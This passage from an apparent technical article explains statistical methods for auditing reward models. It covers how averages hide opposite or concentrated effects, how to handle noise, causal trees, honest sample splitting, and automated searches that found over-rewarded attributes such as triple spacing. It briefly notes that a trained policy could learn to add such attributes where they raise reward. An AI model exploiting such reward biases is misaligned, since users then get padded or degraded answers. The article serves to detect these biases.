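WinoGender, another dataset in the same study, comes closer to a counterfactual rewrite because only a pronoun changes. For example, a technician tells a customer that "he" or "she" could pay with cash. Ghazaryan and Dönmez counted how often the female version scored higher. For the pairs in which the pronoun refers to the person with the occupation, they also subtracted the male score from the female score for each of 60 occupations, then averaged both the signed differences and their absolute values.

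| Model | Female version wins (of 240) | Mean difference | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 64 | −0.873 | 1.253 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 122 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 112 | −0.107 | 0.293 |
| InternLM2-7B | 145 | +0.005 | 0.072 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 155 | −1.175 | 26.975 |

The last two columns are in each model's own reward points, so we can compare them only within a row. For Skywork-8B the mean is 70% of the mean absolute difference, which means that most of the differences favor the male version. For Eurus-RM-7B it is 4%, because occupations with a higher female score add 12.9 points to the mean and those with a higher male score subtract 14.1, which nearly cancel.

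Some of the 26.975 may be noise, though, because random errors cancel in a mean but not in a mean of absolute values. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored the same texts with a different batch size, between 2% and 20% of the WinoGender decisions changed. The changes were most common for InternLM2-7B, ArmoRM-8B and Eurus-RM-7B, whose differences between pronouns were about as large as this numerical noise.

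Eurus-RM-7B also scored the female version higher in most pairs, although its mean difference leans towards the male version. These results may not conflict, because the confidence interval for the mean runs from −10.63 to 7.88 and the two figures cover different sets of pairs. But a model can favor one version in most pairs and the other on average, since a few large differences can outweigh many small ones in the opposite direction.

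ArmoRM-8B was the closest to neutral on WinoGender but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet (−0.687). These results are compatible because the datasets measure different things. A model that followed stereotypes by preferring "she" for half the occupations and "he" for the other half would have a mean difference of zero on WinoGender. Its mean absolute difference would reveal those preferences, but ArmoRM-8B's is tiny even relative to its own narrow reward scale. However, adding an instruction to complete the sentence lowered ArmoRM-8B's log-odds from 0.033 to −0.354, so its neutrality depended partly on the prompt. The same instruction shrank Skywork-8B's preference for the male version from −1.012 to −0.440.

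### Large effects on rare prompts

An average can also hide an effect that is concentrated in a few prompts, even if the effect is never reversed on others. If an attribute adds 2 points to the reward on 1% of prompts and changes nothing on the rest, the average effect is 0.02. The average is also 0.02 in the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, where lists add 2.0 points on 100 how-to requests and subtract 0.2 points on the other 900.

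A small average is also hard to distinguish from zero. Suppose the individual effects within each group in the example have a standard deviation of 2, including any rewriting noise. A z-score is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about -2 are unlikely to occur by chance.

| | Prompts | Mean effect | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1,000 | +0.02 | 0.067 | 0.3 |
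| How-to requests | 100 | +2.0 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Other prompts | 900 | −0.2 | 0.067 | −3 |

An auditor who tested only the overall mean would find no effect, although both groups have clear effects. The how-to effect is easy to detect with a tenth of the data.

More generally, let an attribute have an effect $\delta$ on a share $p$ of the prompts and no effect on the others, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation within each group. With $n$ prompts,

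$$z_{\text{all}} \approx \frac{p\,\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}, \qquad z_{\text{group}} = \frac{\delta\sqrt{pn}}{\sigma}, \qquad \frac{z_{\text{group}}}{z_{\text{all}}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}$$

For a group that makes up 1% of the prompts, the z-score within the group is ten times the overall one. With $\delta=1$ and $\sigma=2$, an auditor would need about 160,000 prompts for an expected overall z-score of 2. Within the group, the auditor would need only 16 prompts, the number expected in a mixed set of 1,600.

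This assumes the auditor already knows which group to look at. A mixed set of 512 prompts, the size Wang and colleagues used, would contain only about five from such a group.

### A different mix of prompts

In the 1,000-prompt example, a small change in the mix of prompts can reverse the sign of the average. The average is zero when how-to requests make up one eleventh (9.1%) of the prompts. An auditor would report that lists slightly raise the reward if how-to requests made up 10% of the set, but slightly lower it if they made up 8%.

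StereoSet's averages also depend on its mix of categories. Skywork-8B favoured the anti-stereotype in 40.9% of the gender and profession pairs, which make up half of the dataset, and in 57.4% of the race and religion pairs. The overall log-odds would be −0.20 if gender and profession made up three quarters of the dataset, and +0.13 if they made up one quarter.

Changes in the mix of prompts are most misleading when a developer compares two versions of a reward model. If the new version gives lists a lower reward on both types of prompt, but the developer has also updated the evaluation set and changed the mix, the average reward for lists could still rise.

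| | Effect on how-to requests | Effect on other prompts | Share of how-to requests | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | +2.0 | −0.2 | 10% | +0.02 |
| New version | +1.8 | −0.3 | 20% | +0.12 |

The average rises sixfold even though the effect has fallen in both groups. This reversal can't happen within one fixed evaluation set, because the group weights stay the same. The developer can avoid it by applying the same weights to both versions. With 10% how-to requests, the new version's average is −0.09.

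We can also split the change between two averages into a part due to the effects and a part due to the mix. If $w_v$ is the share of group $v$, $\Delta$ marks a change and a bar marks the mean of the old and new values,

$$\Delta\bar\tau = \sum_v \bar w_v\,\Delta\tau(v) + \sum_v \bar\tau(v)\,\Delta w_v$$

In the table, the first sum is −0.115 and the second is +0.215, which together give the observed rise of 0.10.

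### The conjoint dispute

Political scientists have long debated what such an average means. In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) criticised colleagues for reading the average effect of a candidate's attribute as the majority's preference. They proved that the two can be opposite even when every respondent chooses rationally.

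A small example shows how. Suppose candidates have three yes-or-no attributes, which makes eight possible candidates. Three voters in ten insist on the first attribute and look at the others only to break ties. The remaining seven prefer candidates without the first attribute, but consider it only when the other two attributes are equal. Against a randomly drawn opponent, the attribute raises a candidate's chance of being chosen by 50 percentage points among the insistent voters and lowers it by 12.5 points among the rest. The average effect is

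$$0.3 \times 50 - 0.7 \times 12.5 = +6.25 \text{ points}$$

although 70% of the voters would rather have a candidate without the attribute. The average mixes the direction of each preference with its intensity.

Defenders of the average accept this but don't regard it as a defect. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so a preference affects a vote only if it is strong enough to outweigh the voter's other preferences. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate, all else being equal, but hardly anyone would vote on that basis, so an average effect near zero would be correct. If the profiles and respondents resemble those in a real election, the average equals the attribute's effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote. The defenders add that the share of voters who prefer an attribute can't be reliably estimated from ordinary conjoint data, because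 each respondent makes only a few choices.

*Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data* (Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu, 2026) uses a neural network to estimate the share of respondents who favour an attribute. The network uses characteristics such as party, age and education to predict how much respondents value each attribute. In a candidate experiment with 1,191 respondents, gender had a small average effect that was not statistically significant, but the network estimated that 83% of respondents preferred women. The average effect of empathy was also near zero, with an estimated 49% of respondents in favour of empathetic candidates and 51% against. The paper describes a sharp partisan divide over empathy, which seems too strong, since the estimated share in favour was 56% among Democrats and 38% among Republicans.

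The 83% is the share of respondents for whom the network predicts a preference for women, and the network predicts the same preference for any two people with the same recorded characteristics. The average preference for women was 0.11 on the model's scale. If the predictions are normally distributed, a share of 83% implies that their standard deviation is only about 0.12. If preferences also varied among people with identical characteristics, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the true share who prefer women would be about 58%. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out such differences and that nobody has yet worked out valid confidence intervals for these shares.

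Their results also support the defenders on intensity. Gender accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how much respondents valued different candidates, compared with 66% for the policy agenda. In a second experiment, an estimated fewer than 5% of respondents favoured any of seven undemocratic actions. Yet by the same estimates, 88% of conservatives and 40% of liberals would accept a candidate from their own party who prosecuted journalists.

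The objection by Abramson and colleagues carries more weight in an audit of a reward model than in the study of elections. The case for the average relies on an election adding all the votes together, so that one voter's strong preference can outweigh the weak preferences of several others. The readers of a language model's answers don't share an outcome in this way. Someone who gets a padded answer to a medical question gains nothing when someone else gets a concise answer to a maths question.

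Shares are also much easier to estimate in practice for responses than for people. *What's the Harm?* (2022) points out that a change with an average effect of zero may still harm many people, and that even a randomised experiment can only put bounds on how many. An auditor with both versions of every response can count the negative effects, as long as the rewriting noise is small.

The share of prompts on which an attribute raises the reward is also incomplete on its own, because it omits the size of the effect. A reward model might score responses with semicolons higher on 95% of prompts, but by only 0.01 points, which would rarely change which response wins. Separate means for each group show both the direction and size of the effect, and opposite effects in different groups don't cancel out. The overall mean is still a good measure of how much the expected reward would change if a policy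 added the attribute to every response. A policy that learns to add it only where it raises the reward can gain more.

### Other summaries and their sensitivity to noise

Several other summaries show effects that a mean hides, but most of them are more sensitive to noise. The first column of the next table uses the 1,000-prompt example with no variation within the groups. The second adds random rewriting noise with a standard deviation of 1 point to each response. The third uses the mean effect of triple spacing for each of the twenty topics on which Wang and colleagues tested it.

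| | Lists, true effects | Lists, with noise | Triple spacing, by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Share of positive effects | 10% | 48% | 65% |
| Standard deviation | 0.66 | 1.20 | 1.57 |
| Mean absolute effect | 0.38 | 0.93 | 1.32 |
| Highest group mean | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.37 |

For triple spacing, where sampling error is small, every summary except the mean shows at once that the attribute matters.

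Noise pulls the share of positive effects towards 50%. In the example, it makes lists appear to help on nearly half of the prompts when they help on only 10%. Shrinking each estimate towards the average can push the share towards 0% or 100% instead, because it can move nearly all of the estimates to the same side of zero, as may have happened with the neural network's predictions for gender. An auditor also can't safely calculate the share from a corrected mean and standard deviation. In the example, a normal distribution with the true mean of 0.02 and the true standard deviation of 0.66 would have 51% of its effects above zero, not 10%.

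**Standard deviation.** Noise always inflates it. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), a paper on how unevenly models perform across groups, proves this for the variance between groups and for two related measures, the mean absolute deviation and the largest difference. For the variance there is a simple correction, which *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) traces to a 1954 paper by Cochran. It subtracts the average squared standard error of the $K$ group estimates and replaces a negative result with zero:

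$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}\big(\tau(v)\big) = \max\Big(0,\; \operatorname{Var}\big(\hat\tau(v)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_v \text{SE}_v^2\Big)$$

The correction lowers the standard deviation of Skywork-8B's four log-odds on StereoSet only from 0.47 to 0.45, so sampling error explains very little of the disagreement between types.

The correction matters more when groups are small. Suppose an attribute has no effect on any of 1,000 prompts, but the measured effects have a standard deviation of 2. With 10 equal groups, the group means will have a standard deviation of about 0.2. With 100 groups, it will be about 0.6. An auditor who compared the two groupings without the correction would conclude that the effect varies more across the smaller groups.

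Noise also inflates the **mean absolute effect**, and there is no equally simple correction, but two independent rewriting runs can bracket the true value. The ordinary calculation gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, the auditor multiplies each effect measured in the second run by the sign (+1 or −1) of the same effect in the first run, then averages the products. If the errors average zero, this average is at most the true mean absolute effect, apart from sampling error. In the list example, the lower bound would be about 0.22 and the upper bound 0.93, while the true value is 0.38.

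Noise barely affects the **highest group mean** in the list example because there are only two groups and both are large. With many small groups, the highest mean usually belongs to a group whose errors happened to be positive. If the 1,000 prompts on which the attribute has no effect were split into 10 groups, the highest group mean would be about 0.3 on average. With 100 groups, it would be about 1.6. New prompts from the group with the highest mean would give a figure closer to zero.

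The worst group is the one with the largest excess effect, which may not be the one with the highest mean. The reference effects also add noise. With 100 human judgments per group, a reference effect near zero has a standard error of about 0.2 reward points. If 20 groups had no true excess, this error alone would make the largest measured excess almost 0.4 points.

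## Finding the groups where an attribute is over-rewarded

An auditor can choose groups in advance and test them, or let an algorithm propose them. Both approaches need the attribute's effect on reward for each response, measured with a pair of rewrites, and a record of features that the attribute doesn't change. They find groups where the effect is unusual. The auditor then has to compare each group's effect with its reference effect to decide whether the attribute is over-rewarded.

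### Testing groups named in advance

Suppose an auditor suspects that a reward model treats how-to requests differently. Let $H_i$ be 1 if prompt $i$ is a how-to request and 0 otherwise, and let $\delta_{ij}$ be the measured effect of a list on response $j$ to that prompt. The auditor fits the regression

$$\delta_{ij} = \alpha + \beta H_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the mean effect on other prompts and $\beta$ is how much larger the effect is on how-to requests. In the example of 1,000 prompts, $\alpha$ is −0.2 and $\beta$ is 2.2. Statisticians call $\beta$ an interaction coefficient because it would multiply the product of two labels, one for the list and one for the how-to request, in a regression on the scores themselves.

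The regression can include several features at once. For instance, triple spacing raised the reward on conspiracy prompts, but several of those responses were one-line refusals. If the regression includes both the topic and a label for refusals, the topic coefficient compares refusals with refusals and full answers with full answers. This works only if both kinds of response occur in more than one topic.

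When an audit uses several responses per prompt, the usual formula also gives standard errors that are too small. In the earlier example, a within-group variance of 0.25 consisted of 0.16 from prompts and 0.09 from responses. With five responses to each of 200 prompts, the usual formula treats all 1,000 effects as independent and gives the mean a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/1000}=0.016$. The correct value is $\sqrt{0.16/200+0.09/1000}=0.030$, almost twice as large. Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating the prompt as the independent unit.

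Repeated rewrites of one response raise the same problem. Wang and colleagues pooled results from three rewriters to calculate confidence intervals for lists and other formats. If those results correlate at about 0.5 between rewriters, treating them as independent makes an interval about 30% too narrow. The gap of 2.28 points between how-to and mixed prompts is far too large for this to matter, but it could matter for smaller differences.

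### How many prompts a comparison needs

Differences between groups need much more data than averages do. If measured effects have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the mean over $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Now divide the prompts into two equal groups. Each group's mean has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n/2}$, so the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

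This is twice the standard error of the overall mean. The required sample grows with the square of the standard error, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many prompts as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting a difference half as large takes sixteen times as many.

The next table assumes $\sigma=2$, one response per prompt, and an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

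| What the auditor wants to detect | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Average effect of 0.5 | 125 |
| Difference of 0.5 between equal halves | 500 |
| Difference of 0.5 when one group is 10% of the prompts | 1,400 |
| Difference of 0.25 between equal halves | 2,000 |

The statistics blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) describes a study that has 80% power to detect its main effect, where the interaction is half as large. The main effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The interaction is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, because it is half the size and its standard error is twice as large, so the study has about 11% power to detect it. Interaction estimates that reach significance are, on average, about three and a half times the true size.

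The factor of sixteen assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes interactions that reverse an effect from those that remove or only weaken it, because they need very different sample sizes. If an attribute adds 1 point on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 point on the rest, the average effect is zero and the difference between groups is 2. With $\sigma=2$, about 31 prompts are enough to detect that difference, while no number of prompts would reveal an average effect. The reversals that matter most in an audit are therefore among the interactions that need the fewest prompts to detect, provided the auditor compares the right groups.

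A common mistake is to test each group separately and infer that the effects differ when only one is significant. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this among the reasons so many studies with too few participants seem to find interactions. Suppose the effect is 0.5 on how-to requests and 0.3 on other prompts, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.28, so the data provide hardly any evidence that the groups differ.

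### Learning the groups from data

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences often don't know which groups to compare, so they use machine learning to predict the size of an effect from a case's features. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) compares three general methods for doing this. All three are meant for data that include only one of each case's two possible outcomes, such as a collection of responses where some contain a list and others don't.

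The S-learner, which did fairly well on CEBaB's restaurant reviews, fits a single model to all the responses, then switches the attribute label to see how the prediction changes. Because the label is only one input among many, the model may not use it. This is an advantage if the true effect is mostly zero, but otherwise it can bias the estimates towards zero.

The T-learner fits one model to responses with the attribute and another to responses without it, then subtracts the second model's predictions from the first's. Künzel and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a treatment that adds exactly 1 to every outcome. There are enough untreated cases to fit a curve with jumps, but the ten treated cases are only enough to fit a straight line. Subtracting the curve from the line gives an estimated effect that jumps up and down, although the true effect is constant.

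The X-learner uses these two models to fill in the missing outcomes. For a response with a list, it subtracts the predicted score without a list from the actual score. For a response without one, it subtracts the actual score from the predicted score with a list. It then regresses these imputed effects on the features separately in each set and combines the two results. In simulations, no method was best in every case, but the X-learner did particularly well when one set was much larger than the other.

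Künzel and colleagues applied the X-learner to an experiment with 229,461 registered voters in Michigan, some of whom received a letter promising to tell their neighbours whether they had voted. The letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average, and earlier analyses with simple linear models had found no variation in its effect. The X-learner estimated the largest effect for people who had voted in three of the previous five elections. The researchers also found evidence that the letter lowered turnout for a small number of those who had voted only once.

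These recipes exist because nobody can observe a voter both with and without the letter. If individual effects were observable, Künzel and colleagues write, one could simply fit a regression of them on the features. Paired rewrites let an auditor do almost exactly that:

$$\delta_i = f(V_i) + e_i$$

where $V_i$ contains the features of the prompt and response, and $f$ can be any regression model. The auditor doesn't need to model which responses tend to have lists, because every response appears in both versions. Nor does the model have to predict the level of the scores, which depends heavily on the prompt and cancels in the difference.

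Because of this simplification, the algorithm can't separate the effect of the attribute from the effect of other changes the rewriter tends to make, such as adding a missing step to how-to answers. A flexible model is good at finding such patterns, so the auditor should read some of the rewrites in any group the model proposes and measure the effect again with another rewriter.

### Causal trees and honest estimates

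Regression trees divide responses into groups with readable descriptions, which predictions for individual responses don't provide. The algorithm tries many ways of splitting the data in two, such as by topic or by the length of the response without the attribute, and chooses the one that best separates large outcomes from small ones. It then splits each part again. The final groups, called leaves, have descriptions such as "how-to requests with a plain answer of more than 150 words".

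Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, adapted this method to treatment effects. An ordinary tree fitted to outcomes also splits on features that change the outcome but not the effect. For a reward model, it might separate prompts where every response scores well from prompts where every response scores badly. Their causal tree instead chooses splits that separate cases with different effects, and it estimates those effects from treated and untreated cases. With paired rewrites, an ordinary regression tree can find such splits when fitted to $\delta_i$.

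Athey and Imbens also changed how the groups' effects are estimated. They call a tree honest if one sample determines the groups and a separate sample supplies the estimates. When both samples contain $n$ cases, their criterion for observed outcomes becomes, with measured effects as the outcomes,

$$\sum_\ell p_\ell\,\bar\delta_\ell^{\,2} \;-\; \frac{2}{n}\sum_\ell S_\ell^2$$

where $p_\ell$ is the share of cases in leaf $\ell$, $\bar\delta_\ell$ is their mean effect and $S_\ell^2$ is their variance. The first term grows as the leaves' means move apart. The second is a penalty for noisy estimates, and each extra leaf adds to it.

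In the list example, with 500 prompts for building the tree and a standard deviation of 2 within each group, the criterion is −0.017 without a split. Separating how-to requests from other prompts raises it to $0.436-0.032=0.404$, so the algorithm makes the split. Splitting the how-to requests again at random would raise the first term by 0.008 on average because of noise, but would add 0.016 to the penalty. Even so, about 16% of these random splits would increase the criterion by chance, and an algorithm that tries hundreds of splits will find many of them. Athey and Imbens therefore also use cross-validation, which checks splits on data not used to choose them.

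In their simulations, 90% confidence intervals from honest causal trees contained the true effect 89% to 90% of the time. When the same data were used both to choose the groups and to estimate their effects, the intervals contained it only 80% to 85% of the time. Honest trees were less accurate, however, because each step had only half of the data. Trees that used all the data for both steps had a mean squared error 7% to 24% lower. An auditor who wants only a rough prediction for each response might accept the less reliable intervals, but shouldn't when reporting a group's effect as a finding.

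A causal forest, developed by Stefan Wager and Susan Athey, averages many trees built on random subsamples. This makes the predictions smoother but no longer gives a single set of groups to describe. Its confidence intervals for individual predictions are valid only with very few features, as Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) note in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022) proves that single causal trees, when shallow and honest, can also remain wrong about some kinds of case however large the sample. A leaf's mean is still a valid estimate for the leaf as a whole, but it may be a poor estimate for a particular prompt within it.

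### One honest split

To see how much reusing the data inflates an effect, suppose an auditor has 1,000 prompts, 50 on each of 20 topics. An attribute's true effect varies across topics with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and individual measurements within each topic have a standard deviation of 2. The auditor puts 25 prompts from each topic in the first half and 25 in the second.

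In the first half, each topic's mean has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{25}=0.4$. The auditor ranks the topics by these means and forms three groups. If the true effects and the errors are normally distributed, repeating this audit many times would give the following averages.

| Group chosen on the first half | Mean in the first half | Mean in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Top five topics | +0.71 | +0.32 |
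| Middle ten topics | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Bottom five topics | −0.51 | −0.12 |
| Top minus bottom | 1.21 | 0.44 |

The second half gives unbiased estimates of these groups' means, because its errors did not influence the choice of topics. In the first half, the gap between the top and bottom groups is almost three times too large. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.25 for that gap, so an auditor who reused the first half would report a z-score of about 4.8. The second half would give about 1.7, which is not significant at the 5% level. The topics do differ, but with this much noise, 1,000 prompts are barely enough to show it.

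All responses to one prompt must go into the same half. Otherwise, the errors in the two halves will be correlated. The same problem can arise when similar prompts are split between the halves. Wang and colleagues generated several prompts from each imagined situation, so an auditor with such data would do better to put all the prompts from one situation in the same half.

### Sorting prompts by predicted effect

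The result of a single random split depends partly on chance, and an auditor who tries several splits may be tempted to report the most striking one. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the whole analysis over many splits and report medians. To account for the random splitting, they double the median p-value and treat the median limits of many 95% confidence intervals as only a 90% interval.

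Their method also asks less of the learning algorithm. With many features, no algorithm can reliably recover how the effect depends on all of them unless the true relationship is unusually simple. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore use the algorithm's predictions only to sort the cases. For paired rewrites, the procedure has three steps:

1. Train any model on the first half of the prompts to predict the effect from the features.
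2. Use it to predict the effect for every prompt in the second half, and sort those prompts into, say, five groups from the lowest prediction to the highest.
3. Average the measured effects in each group.

These averages are called sorted-group effects. If the mean is clearly larger in the highest group than in the lowest, the model's predictions reflect real variation in the effect. The auditor can then compare the features of the two groups, such as the share of how-to requests or the typical length of the plain answer, to learn for what kinds of prompts the attribute has a large effect.

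Regressing the measured effects on the predictions shows how accurate the predicted differences are. A slope of 1 means that they are the right size on average, and a slope of 0 means that the predictions have no linear relationship with the measured effects. In the example with 20 topics, predicting each prompt's effect with its topic's mean in the first half gives a slope of about 0.36.

Chernozhukov and colleagues also simulated a treatment that had no effect on anyone. When they sorted cases by a random forest's predictions and averaged those same predictions, some groups appeared to benefit and others to be harmed. The averages of outcomes from the second half of the data were much closer to zero.

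Similar means in all five groups don't prove that the effect is constant. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that these algorithms may miss real variation when there are many features and few cases. Sorting prompts into fifths also hides small groups. If lists are heavily over-rewarded on 1% of prompts, even a perfect model would put those prompts into a top fifth where they make up only 5% of the prompts.

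### Many tests and opposite signs

An auditor who tests 17 attributes on 20 topics runs 340 tests. If no attribute had any effect, about 17 tests would still be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a test would need a p-value below about 0.00015, or a z-score beyond about ±3.8, to count as significant.

Medical journals and the US drug regulator deal with the problem by requiring researchers to name their subgroups before a trial begins. Chernozhukov and colleagues object that this throws away much of the information in a rich dataset. Splitting the data is a compromise. If the auditor uses the first half to choose the five most promising combinations of attribute and topic, only five tests remain for the second half, and the required z-score falls to about 2.6. Halving the sample divides z-scores by about 1.4, so this is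 equivalent to a threshold of about 3.6 on the full data. In this case, an effect that makes the shortlist is no harder to detect than it would be without the split.

A significant interaction shows that effects differ, but not that they have opposite signs. The distinction matters to a developer, since an attribute that is over-rewarded everywhere calls for a different response from one that raises the reward on some prompts and lowers it on others. Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for opposite signs in 1985, for clinical trials in which a drug might help some patients and harm others. It starts from the z-score $z_v$ of each group's effect and adds up the squares separately for positive and negative effects:

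$$Q^+ = \sum_{z_v>0} z_v^2, \qquad Q^- = \sum_{z_v<0} z_v^2$$

The test finds opposite signs if the smaller of the two sums exceeds a critical value, which at the 5% level is 2.71 for two groups, 4.23 for three and 5.43 for four. With two groups, one z-score must therefore be above 1.645 and the other below −1.645.

Skywork-8B's results on StereoSet pass the test easily. From the numbers of pairs and wins, the z-scores are about −4.2 for gender, −4.5 for profession, +4.5 for race and +1.8 for religion. The squared z-scores sum to 37.6 for the negative effects and 23.2 for the positive ones, both far above 5.43. The reward model therefore favours stereotypes in some categories and anti-stereotypes in others. The groups must be chosen without using the data being tested, because an auditor who first collected the topics with negative effects into one group would almost always find opposite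 signs.

### Searching for attributes in natural language

The methods so far need an attribute to test. Wang and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, fixing 20 topics in advance and searching within each for attributes that Skywork-V2-8B over-rewards. They wanted attributes with a high mean effect on reward and a low win rate with the judge. The search works as follows:

1. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
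2. Another language model receives several answers to one prompt with their scores reversed, so that the best-scoring answers appear to be the worst. It proposes attributes that are more common in the apparently bad answers. The instructions don't mention reward models' biases, which might prompt it to repeat known examples.
3. A language model groups similar proposals, leaving 64 candidates.
4. GPT-5 mini adds each candidate attribute to answers from a small batch of prompts, 16 in the first round and 32 in later ones. The reward model and the judge compare the versions with and without it.
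5. The program discards many of the candidates with the lowest effect on reward or the highest win rate. From the rest it keeps the 16 with the best combinations of the two.
6. A language model proposes four variations of each survivor, and the old and new candidates enter the next round together. After five rounds, ten remain.

Each search tests about 320 attributes. Wang and colleagues then measured the attributes that each search selected on separate prompts with all three rewriters, and kept those that were significant for both the reward model and the judge after a Bonferroni correction. They removed duplicates and harmless attributes by hand, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

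The last step tested the 17 candidate attributes on prompts that the search had not used. Each attribute had one p-value per rewriter. Wang and colleagues doubled the second-smallest, then multiplied it by 17, the number of candidates. For example, p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.3 give $2\times0.0002\times17=0.0068$, which passes their threshold of 0.01 even though the effect was not significant with one rewriter. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven may include some real biases, because the threshold was strict.

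The search can find attributes that nobody would have thought to test, such as triple spacing. On the political topic, one sampled answer happened to contain a typo, and the language model proposed "minor spelling or typographical errors" as an attribute.

| Round | Attribute | Effect on reward | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
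| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two attributes lowered the reward, so a search that kept only attributes with a positive effect would have stopped there. The figures from such small batches are also rough; the later measurement for triple spacing on political questions was 1.39, more than three times the figure in the last row.

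Wang and colleagues compared this five-round search with three-round and single-round versions that tested the same number of attributes. Five rounds gave the best results and a single round the worst. They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence for the ranking.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the search misses by giving a reward model artificial preferences for lists, section headers and opening phrases such as "Sure". The language model usually proposed the right attribute if a fair number of the sampled answers had it and a fair number didn't, but it often failed if nearly all or nearly none did. The researchers conclude that the search has probably not missed any obvious and widespread bias.

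Wang and colleagues found that triple spacing raised the reward even more on prompts about conspiracy theories and the assistant's consciousness than on political questions, yet their search reported it only for political questions. The search probably needed a lucky starting point, such as the answer with the typo. An auditor who finds that an attribute is over-rewarded on one topic should therefore measure its effect on all the others, as Wang and colleagues did.

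He et al. used their trained explainer to generate possible reasons why RM-Mistral-7B preferred one response to the other in each of 50 pairs. They discarded reasons that failed the test with edited responses and merged the rest into six general patterns, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. This is an easy way to find candidate attributes, but merging them across prompts discards the information about where each one applies.

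### Features whose value changes between datasets

The data used to train reward models can also suggest where to look. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for features that explain people's choices, without specifying them in advance. They found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method in which a language model reads the comparisons and proposes principles that explain them.

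Movva and colleagues first convert both responses in a pair to embeddings and subtract one from the other. For each dataset, they then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents its input with a few features at a time, to learn 32 features from these differences. About four are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong. A second language model checks the description on 300 other pairs, and features that fail are dropped. A logistic regression then estimates how much each remaining feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

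To compare datasets fairly, Movva and colleagues had a language model label the same features in 10,000 response pairs from each. Some features helped a response in one dataset and hurt it in another. On LMArena, where users of a public website vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Jokes and an informal tone helped on Reddit and LMArena, but flippant jokes hurt in HH-RLHF, and informality had the largest negative effect of any compared feature in PRISM.

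Developers often train one reward model on a mixture of such datasets. The model may learn something close to the average preference, or it may learn to tell which dataset a prompt resembles and reward informality on some kinds of prompt but not others. Movva and colleagues didn't test this, but features whose effect changes sign between datasets are good candidates for auditing with rewritten responses.

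Preferences can also vary within a dataset. Movva and colleagues fit a model that lets each feature's effect vary by annotator in Community Alignment, a dataset with many judgments from each annotator. Annotators disagreed most about paragraphs versus bulleted lists. They preferred lists on average, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. An auditor could fit the same kind of model with prompt types in place of annotators to estimate how much an attribute's effect varies between types, without running a separate regression for each.

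Community Alignment also found that responses emphasising environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Most of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they disliked the subject because it was irrelevant to the question. The dataset has too few prompts that ask about sustainability, so a reward model trained on these choices could also penalise the subject when a user asks about it.

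These are correlations between features and human choices, so they have the same weakness as any comparison of existing responses. The datasets also differ in their annotators, prompts and responses, and any of these could reverse a preference. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, so the method can't find groups among them. On average, the features captured only about two thirds of what a trained reward model could predict about people's choices.

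### Groups missing from the audit prompts

A dataset can reveal a preference only if its responses differ in the relevant feature. Movva and colleagues make this point about PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received the same instructions. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from one model told to express diverse values, and differed more in subject matter. Collecting more votes on the same responses would not change how they differ.

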